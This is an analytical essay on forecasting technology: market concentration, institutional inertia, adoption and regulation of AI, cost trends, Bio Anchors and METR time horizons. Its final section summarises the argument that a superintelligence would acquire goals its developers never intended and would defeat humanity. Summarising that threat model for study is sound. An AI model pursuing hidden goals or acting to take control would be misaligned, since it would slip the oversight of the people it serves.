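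Capital may be the hardest barrier for a new company to overcome. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent well over $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it on data centres. If training costs kept growing by a factor of 3.1 a year from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, training a single model would cost about $12 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra expect this growth to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the economy forever.

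They take xAI's quick rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. That is true, but xAI's founder was one of the richest people in the world, and a market that only billionaires, governments and the largest companies can enter could still be very concentrated.

### IBM and Microsoft

IBM once dominated the computer industry, then lost that dominance. In the 1960s it sold around 70% of the computers in the United States. It could spread its development costs over more customers than any rival, and customers who had written programs for IBM machines found it expensive to switch to another maker.

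The US government filed an antitrust case against IBM in 1969 and dropped it in 1982. By then, other companies had built a large business in smaller, cheaper computers. IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 with a machine it had quickly assembled from other companies' products, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Rivals could buy the same products and were soon selling compatible computers for less. IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005.

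Market power had moved to the operating system. Developers wrote programs for Microsoft Windows because most people used it, and people bought Windows because it ran the most programs. By the late 1990s, Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. O'Reilly credits open-source software with helping the internet escape this monopoly, and open protocols with keeping it open to everyone. Smartphones later gave people another way to go online, but nearly all smartphones use an operating system from Google or Apple.

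Someone in 1965 could have correctly reasoned from costs that computing would continue to have dominant firms. But they would probably have expected the dominant firm to make large computers, because nobody was yet selling operating systems for personal ones.

### Which forecast is safest

Chip manufacturing supports the most confident forecast. A new factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and even experienced manufacturers struggle to match TSMC. A few companies will therefore probably still make nearly all advanced AI chips in 2030, with TSMC the largest. We can name the likely leader because this market is already established. The forecast would be wrong if TSMC made less than half of the world's new AI computing power in 2030. A war over Taiwan could cause that very quickly.

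A forecast that Nvidia will keep its dominance is less safe, because its best customers are trying to do without its chips. If they succeed, its profit margin will probably fall before its revenue does, since a company's revenue can keep growing in an expanding market even while it loses share.

For models, rising costs make it likely that only a few companies will stay at the frontier. That doesn't imply a single winner, and the evidence so far is against one. The clearest sign of a change would be a growing lead, especially if it came from a company using its own AI to build the next one. Holding the lead for a year would not be enough, because GPT-4 did so for about that long and then lost it. If one company stayed at least six months ahead of every rival for two years, the case for expecting a monopoly would be much stronger. Outsiders might notice such a lead late, because a company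 can use its best model internally for months before releasing it.

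## Does the slowness of institutions make the course of a technology predictable?

A company can release a new AI model every few months, but a parliament may need years to pass a law about it, and a hospital may need longer to change how its doctors work. Institutional inertia is the tendency of laws, organisations and habits to change more slowly than the conditions around them. It appeals to forecasters because slow things ought to be easier to predict than fast ones, but some people use it to predict that society will have decades to adapt to AI, and others that safeguards will come too late.

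### Lag, momentum and control

William Ogburn, who helped compile the list of 148 multiple inventions, gave the best-known account of inertia in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He thought machines and other material things usually change first, and the laws and customs for dealing with them change later. He called this delay cultural lag. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870, factory machinery was injuring many American workers, but a worker who wanted compensation still had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Wisconsin's compensation law, the first lasting one in any state, took effect in 1911, roughly 40 years later.

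Ogburn's account is fairly reliable about the order of events, since legislators seldom regulate a machine before it exists, but much less reliable about the length of the lag. Germany had similar factories and passed a national accident insurance law in 1884, 27 years before Wisconsin's took effect. That difference came from politics, so nobody could have predicted it from the machines.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought a technology gets harder to steer as it ages. While it is young, people can still decide what it is for and how far it spreads. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, customers and debts, which all favour continuing in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum.

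His example was a German chemical firm that learned before the First World War to make ammonia at very high pressure. The war left it with huge plants and many specialists, so it found a new use for them in making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, oil was so cheap that this petrol could not compete. But the firm, by then part of IG Farben, had invested too much to stop easily, and in December 1933 it signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the fuel.

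If Hughes is right, the course of an old system should be easier to forecast than that of a young one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is a problem for governments, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

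O'Reilly's argument about dominant firms partly solves this problem, because people can foresee harms that follow from how a company makes money. He describes his own examples with hindsight, but people have made at least one good forecast of this type. In 1998, the year they founded Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and against users. Google began selling search adverts about two years later.

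However, early knowledge solves only half of the dilemma, because people may still fail to act on it. In the 1920s, General Motors and its partners began selling petrol with added lead, which made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 doctors warned a government conference that exhaust fumes could poison the public. Controlling the fuel would have cost little while it was new, but sales went ahead. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and finished doing so for road vehicles in 1996.

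### Factories and the electric dynamo

The standard example of slow adoption is factory electricity. The economic historian Paul David studied it because economists in the 1980s were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He compared computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) found that motors made up about 78% of factory power capacity by 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one.

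In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts (Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant redesigning the factory, and replacing an old factory that still worked wasn't profitable.

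For about three decades, American manufacturers increased their output per unit of labour and capital by less than 1% a year. David and Wright found that the rate rose to more than 5% between 1919 and 1929. At 5% a year, a factory produces 63% more from the same inputs after a decade, compared with about 10% more at 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity may not explain all of the increase, since wages had also risen as immigration fell, giving owners another reason to reorganise.

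Part of this delay was predictable. Suppose a factory lasts 40 years and its owner electrifies only when rebuilding it. If the factories' ages are evenly spread, owners rebuild one in 40 each year, and half of all factories have electricity after 20 years, however good the motors are. The calculation works because buildings wear out at a known rate. Professional rules and working habits have no known lifetime, so nobody can make the same calculation for a hospital or law firm that might adopt AI.

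The example also comes from a technology that turned out to be transformative. Many other technologies had disappointing early effects and never improved. We therefore can't tell from weak productivity figures whether AI is like the dynamo in 1900 or like a technology people have since forgotten.

### Two forecasts from the same inertia

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. In their account, a new AI method affects the economy only after several steps:

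1. Researchers invent the method.
2. Companies build products that use it.
3. People learn to use the products well.
4. Organisations, laws and professions change to take advantage of them.

Each step from building AI models to adopting them has its own speed limit, so faster progress in models does little to speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that the quality of AI models is not evidence for or against their view. This makes the pace of adoption the main test of their forecast.

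Their opponents argue that a sufficiently capable AI would remove these limits itself. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument, such a system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation, and solve the problems that slow its own deployment. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out how to rearrange the machines, but an advanced AI might plan its own introduction. That seems plausible for tasks inside a single firm, but less plausible where the delay comes from a clinical trial, a court or a vote, because other people control those.

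Other writers use inertia to predict that governments will act too late. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, writes in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) that governments are mostly debating, drafting and waiting while the technology moves much faster.

Both forecasts could start from the same slow institutions, but they differ over whether the people adopting AI or the people regulating it are slower. Suppose a harmful use takes ten years on average to become common and a law against it takes five, and that the yearly chance of each stays constant until it happens. The law then comes first two times in three. If the harmful use takes only two years on average, the law comes first just 29% of the time, so the forecast reverses even though regulators are as slow as before.

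The answer can also depend on the harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A bank may take years to reorganise its work around AI, while a thief can use a new model against the bank the same week. The argument that job losses will be slow therefore doesn't apply to cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, they rely on resilience, meaning that society prepares its defences before dangerous abilities spread. They expect restrictions on the best models to gain a few months at most.

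Their case for resilience depends on governments using the available time well, but they complain in the same essay of "sclerosis in the federal government". They had already acknowledged in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that institutional reform is much less certain than changes in users' habits. Their example was American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

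By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on reform. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly those effects arrive, but they criticise people who only predict delays and don't try to reduce them. If slow clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want researchers to look for ways to speed up the trials. If such reforms succeed, the delays that support their forecast will shrink.

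### How quickly are people adopting AI?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. Federal Reserve (2026) researchers note that in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figures. Joining the two series therefore produces a jump that reflects the new question rather than a real increase in AI use.

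On the new question, the share of all American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a year, it will reach half by about October 2029. If it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it will reach half around the end of 2028. Electric motors took about 35 years from their first use in factories to supply half of factory power. That was a harder test, because a firm counts as an AI user if one employee drafts an email with it.

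Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in October 2026. The share of firms that use AI therefore understates the share of employees who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 had 32% of employees.

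Businesses have also become good at forecasting their own use. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% did. This is some evidence that inertia helps prediction, because a firm that will use AI in six months has often started planning already, but it doesn't tell us much about the next ten years.

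Deep use of AI is much rarer. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These results could mean that most firms have added AI without reorganising their work, like factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. They could also mean that AI isn't very useful to these firms.

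Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed this as curiosity, noting that the next 100 million apparently took another year, but OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which weakens their example. Their point about how people use ChatGPT has held up better. Nearly a year after it first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

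Narayanan has also cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by less than 1%.

### How quickly are regulators acting?

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements were to take effect in stages. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

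| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stop banned uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The rules on hiring will apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them, if nobody postpones them again. The 16-month postponement is longer than the 11 months in which American businesses' use of AI rose from 17% to 25%. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, so the regulators' slowness delayed the law.

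These dates make the gap look larger than it is, because older laws already apply to AI. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot can still face a malpractice claim. Partly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect doctors to hand their decisions over to AI. They cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors said they used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Employers who use AI in hiring must also follow discrimination law, even before the AI Act's hiring rules take effect.

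Adopters and regulators both seem slow when a use requires an organisation to change, and existing law covers some of what regulators have not yet addressed. Regulators are clearly behind when a use needs only one person and a subscription. The forecast that safeguards will be late is therefore strongest for misuse, and the forecast that adaptation will take decades is strongest for the wider economy. Neither forecast applies to AI companies themselves, which can use a new model internally before anyone else has it.

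### When institutions change quickly

Inertia can also end suddenly. Doctors had been able to see patients by video for years before 2020, but Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid for these visits only in limited circumstances. When COVID-19 arrived, the government relaxed the limits within weeks. The number of Medicare patients using telemedicine rose from about 13,000 a week to nearly 1.7 million in the last week of April 2020. Use later fell substantially but stayed well above its level before the pandemic.

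A shock can also end a country's use of a technology. In late 2010, Germany's parliament extended the lives of the country's 17 nuclear reactors by 12 years on average. The following March, the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima power plant in Japan. By the end of June, the German parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. An analyst who relied on technological momentum at the start of 2011 would have wrongly expected the reactors to keep running.

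Both changes had precursors, however. Telemedicine already worked, and Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to close its reactors. Someone who knew this could have listed the likely changes, but could not have said when a shock would bring one about.

Shocks also make the average delay hard to measure. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of passing in a quiet year and a 50% chance in a year with a major accident, which happens one year in ten. A forecaster who studied only quiet years would expect an average wait of 20 years. The true average is about 10.5 years, and more than half of such laws pass in accident years.

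The AI incidents of 2026 led companies to pause some of their work within weeks, but the only government response by the end of September was a voluntary accord from the White House. The November elections then changed Congress much more than forecasters had expected. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a strong bill, it would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft by China.

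## Can measured trends tell us when a technology will arrive?

Some technologies have become cheaper so steadily that forecasters can extend the trend to predict fairly well when the cost will fall to a certain level. Trends are much less useful for predicting when somebody will build a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Chip makers used Moore's law as a target for the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers who study technology costs apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane production, ties cost to experience rather than time. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of one unit falls by the same percentage.

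Suppose a battery costs $100 and each doubling of total production cuts its cost by 20%. The cost is $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $33 after five. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 10.6% a year, and a forecaster who uses Moore's law with that yearly rate gets the same $33 after ten years. The two forecasts differ only if total production starts to double faster or slower than every two years.

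| Total production doubles every | Cost after ten years, Moore's law | Cost after ten years, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $33 | $11 |
| 2 years | $33 | $33 |
| 4 years | $33 | $57 |

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies and found it about as accurate as Moore's law. For most of these products, total production had grown at a fairly steady percentage each year, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. The test used actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

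Steady growth also makes it hard to tell why costs fall. Manufacturers may get better with practice, or costs may fall for other reasons and the lower prices may lead people to buy more. A government that subsidises production to make a technology cheaper sooner is relying on the first explanation.

### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law by using past data to forecast costs that were already known. For each of 53 technologies, they took six years of cost data, calculated the average yearly change, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and did it again. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with real costs.

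Because they treated costs as a random walk with drift, they could also calculate how large their forecast errors should be. In the simplest version, the real squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. That version assumed that each year's shock was independent of the last, but good years tended to follow good years. When they let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. The match is less impressive because they chose 63% to produce it, but a single value could easily have failed to fit forecasts over 20 different time horizons.

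The choice of technologies also favoured the method. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Their results therefore describe technologies that did keep improving, and don't help identify which new ones will. Way, Ives and colleagues write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

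Even a reliable trend gives only a rough date. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar power that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and did not get cheaper on average. If module prices keep falling by about 10% a year, they will match the rival's price around 2024. But even if the rival's price stays constant, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018 and only a 78% chance in 2033.

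### The projections for solar power

Experts who ignored the trend did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine teams of energy modellers had made of how quickly the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a yearly fall of 15% reduces the cost by 80%, compared with 23% for a yearly fall of 2.6%.

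Many such models used Wright's law, but the modellers added limits because without them the models would have solar replacing everything else implausibly fast. Some set a minimum cost for solar, and others capped how fast it could spread. Real costs repeatedly fell below the minimums, and a plain Wright's law forecast that other researchers published in 2010 was far more accurate. The modelling teams did not intend their projections as forecasts, but governments use such models to plan climate policy.

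If the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, Way and colleagues expect solar electricity to cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with 95% confidence. Under Wright's law, the cost depends on how much solar people have built, so it would fall later if they built more slowly. Any date forecast with Wright's law is therefore conditional on how fast people build.

### Moravec's forecast

Solar power overtakes a rival when its cost falls below a threshold, so the trend and the event are measured in the same units. But AI forecasters usually measure an input, such as computing power, and then have to guess how much the event requires.

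In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and thought human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Yudkowsky writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that computers reached that speed in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed it in 2002. Either date meets Moravec's forecast for computing speed, but human-level AI did not arrive around 2010.

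In Yudkowsky's diagnosis, the date depends on three factors:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much researchers know about building intelligent machines.
3. How much computing power an AGI needs, given what researchers know.

We can read only the first off a graph. The second is hard to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about the third. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we could not work out when the Earth would be destroyed without knowing today's minimum.

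Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that if computing power doubles every year, underestimating the amount needed by a factor of 100 delays the date by only about seven years. That is correct if the estimate of computing power is the only mistake. But a computer as fast as a brain is not intelligent unless someone knows how to program it, and in 2010 nobody did.

Forecasts do not always improve as the event gets closer. Yudkowsky notes that two years before the first aeroplane flight, and two years before the first atomic bomb, some people still thought the event was 50 years away. One of them was Wilbur Wright, who made that prediction about flight to his brother in 1901.

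### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate all three factors in a draft report that became known as Bio Anchors. She asked when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning an AI whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains her method:

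1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly computation will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend on it.
4. Find the probability that developers can afford the required amount in each year.

The first step was the hardest, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six ways to estimate how much computation went into producing it, which she called biological anchors. She measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

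| Anchor | Typical computation needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A neural network comparable to a brain, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A neural network comparable to a brain, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A neural network comparable to a brain, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
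| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm.

The three neural-network anchors differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. This can take within about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered times from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and regarded the choice of time as her largest source of uncertainty.

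Her calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress in AI and came close on both spending and the price of computation. But he thinks her forecast date was about 20 years too late, mostly because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

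The error shows up in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3.0.

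This makes a large difference over the distance that Cotra's model had to cover. Twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a trillionfold increase, takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate. Starting from 2020, that moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the wait to 13 years, so this one number accounts for nearly all of the difference.

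Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that between 2012 and 2019 researchers had cut the computation needed to match an older program's performance by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that a transformative model would be harder to improve than a program with a simple, well-defined test.

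Her adjustment went the wrong way, but the study's unadjusted figure would also have been too low. Halving every 16 months means efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below 3.0. Alexander explains that measured progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had already made most of the easy improvements in matching a 2012 program, while the most advanced AI still had much room to improve.

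### Are the corrected figures right?

Alexander uses the figure of 3.6 for both the expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in ordinary training computation. But Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's original report implies slower growth in effective compute after 2025. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these multiply effective compute by only 2.4 to 2.6 a year.

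At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude would take 29 to 32 years, which fits her median better than 22 years does. She expected faster scaling between 2020 and 2025, so 3.6 might be an average that includes those years. But it is too high for the decades after 2025, so her forecast for that period was further from the recent rate than Alexander's comparison suggests.

The measured growth in algorithmic efficiency has more support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares estimates from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a study of open-model prices. They imply that the computation needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of roughly three to four a year.

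The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training computation, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate includes training after the first stage, which the older estimates mostly left out. It also covers abilities that another developer may already have reached. Developers can reach those partly by copying, so we can't use this rate to predict when the leading model will reach a new ability.

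Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 23 years apart at 3.6 times a year, but less than 13 years apart at 10.7 times a year. If effective compute has grown at the faster rate since 2020, it passed the lifetime anchor's typical value in about 2025. No AI has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, which is some evidence against this lowest anchor.

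None of this confirms the corrected date. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, he got a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander says this matches what people in the field now expect, but their expectations are also forecasts, made by people who have seen the same data. The growth could also slow. Cotra assumed that spending on one model could never exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, and a quantity that grows tenfold a year reaches such limits quickly.

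Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised the model for treating important growth rates as fixed numbers when they were uncertain. I don't think the forecast's later success or failure answers this objection, because it would hold even if Cotra had guessed the right rate.

A range of growth rates would have given early dates more weight. Cotra's model put less than a 10% chance on arrival by the date many forecasters now consider most likely. By 2022, she had moved her own estimate earlier, to 2040.

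### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures what an AI can do, so it is closer than computing power to what people want to know. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

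*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says it may have doubled every four months in 2024. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings.

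| Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 |

The choice of doubling time affects the projected date more than small errors in the starting point do. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had raised some recent readings by up to 20%. An error of that size moves that date by only one to two months.

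Choosing the rate is difficult because the trend seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's. A separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, fitted the data best. But several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

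The faster rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) attributes it to reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 2% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 25-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can at most double the amount without more computation.

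METR has too few long tasks to show clearly whether this slowdown has begun. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, or odds of four to one. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, the AI will succeed on half of 32-hour tasks. If they fall to a quarter each time, it will succeed on half of 16-hour tasks. Only results on longer tasks can show which is right, and with few such tasks, one or two lucky successes can change the answer.

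METR added the warning in May 2026, when it published a reading of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In June it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider the figures robust. A reading of at least 16 hours rules out a sudden collapse in progress, but it is too imprecise to show whether the doubling time is 89 days or four months.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It did not try to fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, and small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where progress will level off.

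Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would leave Yudkowsky's third factor unknown, because someone would still have to judge what horizon a transformative AI needs. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. If that means 120 to 500 working hours, the range spans about two doublings, which adds six months of uncertainty at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest.

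A month-long horizon on METR's tasks would also not mean an AI could do a month of anyone's job. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people with little background on it, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

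Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR compared software with areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of the one for software, it will reach any given length 19 months after software does if both double every 89 days, and nearly four years after if both double every seven months.

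## Can the outcome of advanced AI be forecast without knowing the path?

People who can't say when AGI will arrive may still claim to know how it will turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, to kill everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies little by little, even if no AI ever attacks them. Neither forecast includes a date or a list of events.

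### Hard calls and easy calls

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky expects AGI eventually because people keep working on the problem, they make progress, and human brains show that it can be solved. These reasons don't depend on who builds the first AGI or how. By contrast, a forecast in 1988 that Japan would dominate the world economy depended on many things nobody knew.

Yudkowsky thinks most interesting forecasts are like the one about Japan, because the answer depends on several facts and a forecaster who doesn't know one of them can get it wrong. A good forecaster looks for the rare outcomes that don't depend on the unknown facts. For example, someone could reasonably have worried that a laboratory accident would one day cause a pandemic, but could not have known that a pandemic would start in November 2019.

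Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, open their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by dividing predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but your ticket will almost certainly lose, and an ice cube in hot water will melt even though nobody can follow its molecules. The date superintelligence arrives, the method for building it and the steps by which it would defeat us are hard calls, and Adler, reviewing the book, points out that it gives none of them.

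Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the reasoning behind the book's main easy call. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Companies will build a superintelligence unless somebody stops them, because it would be very profitable and no law of physics prevents it.
2. It will want things its developers did not intend. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers, and they can't read its goals from those numbers.
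3. It will be able to defeat humanity, and it will have little reason to keep people around.

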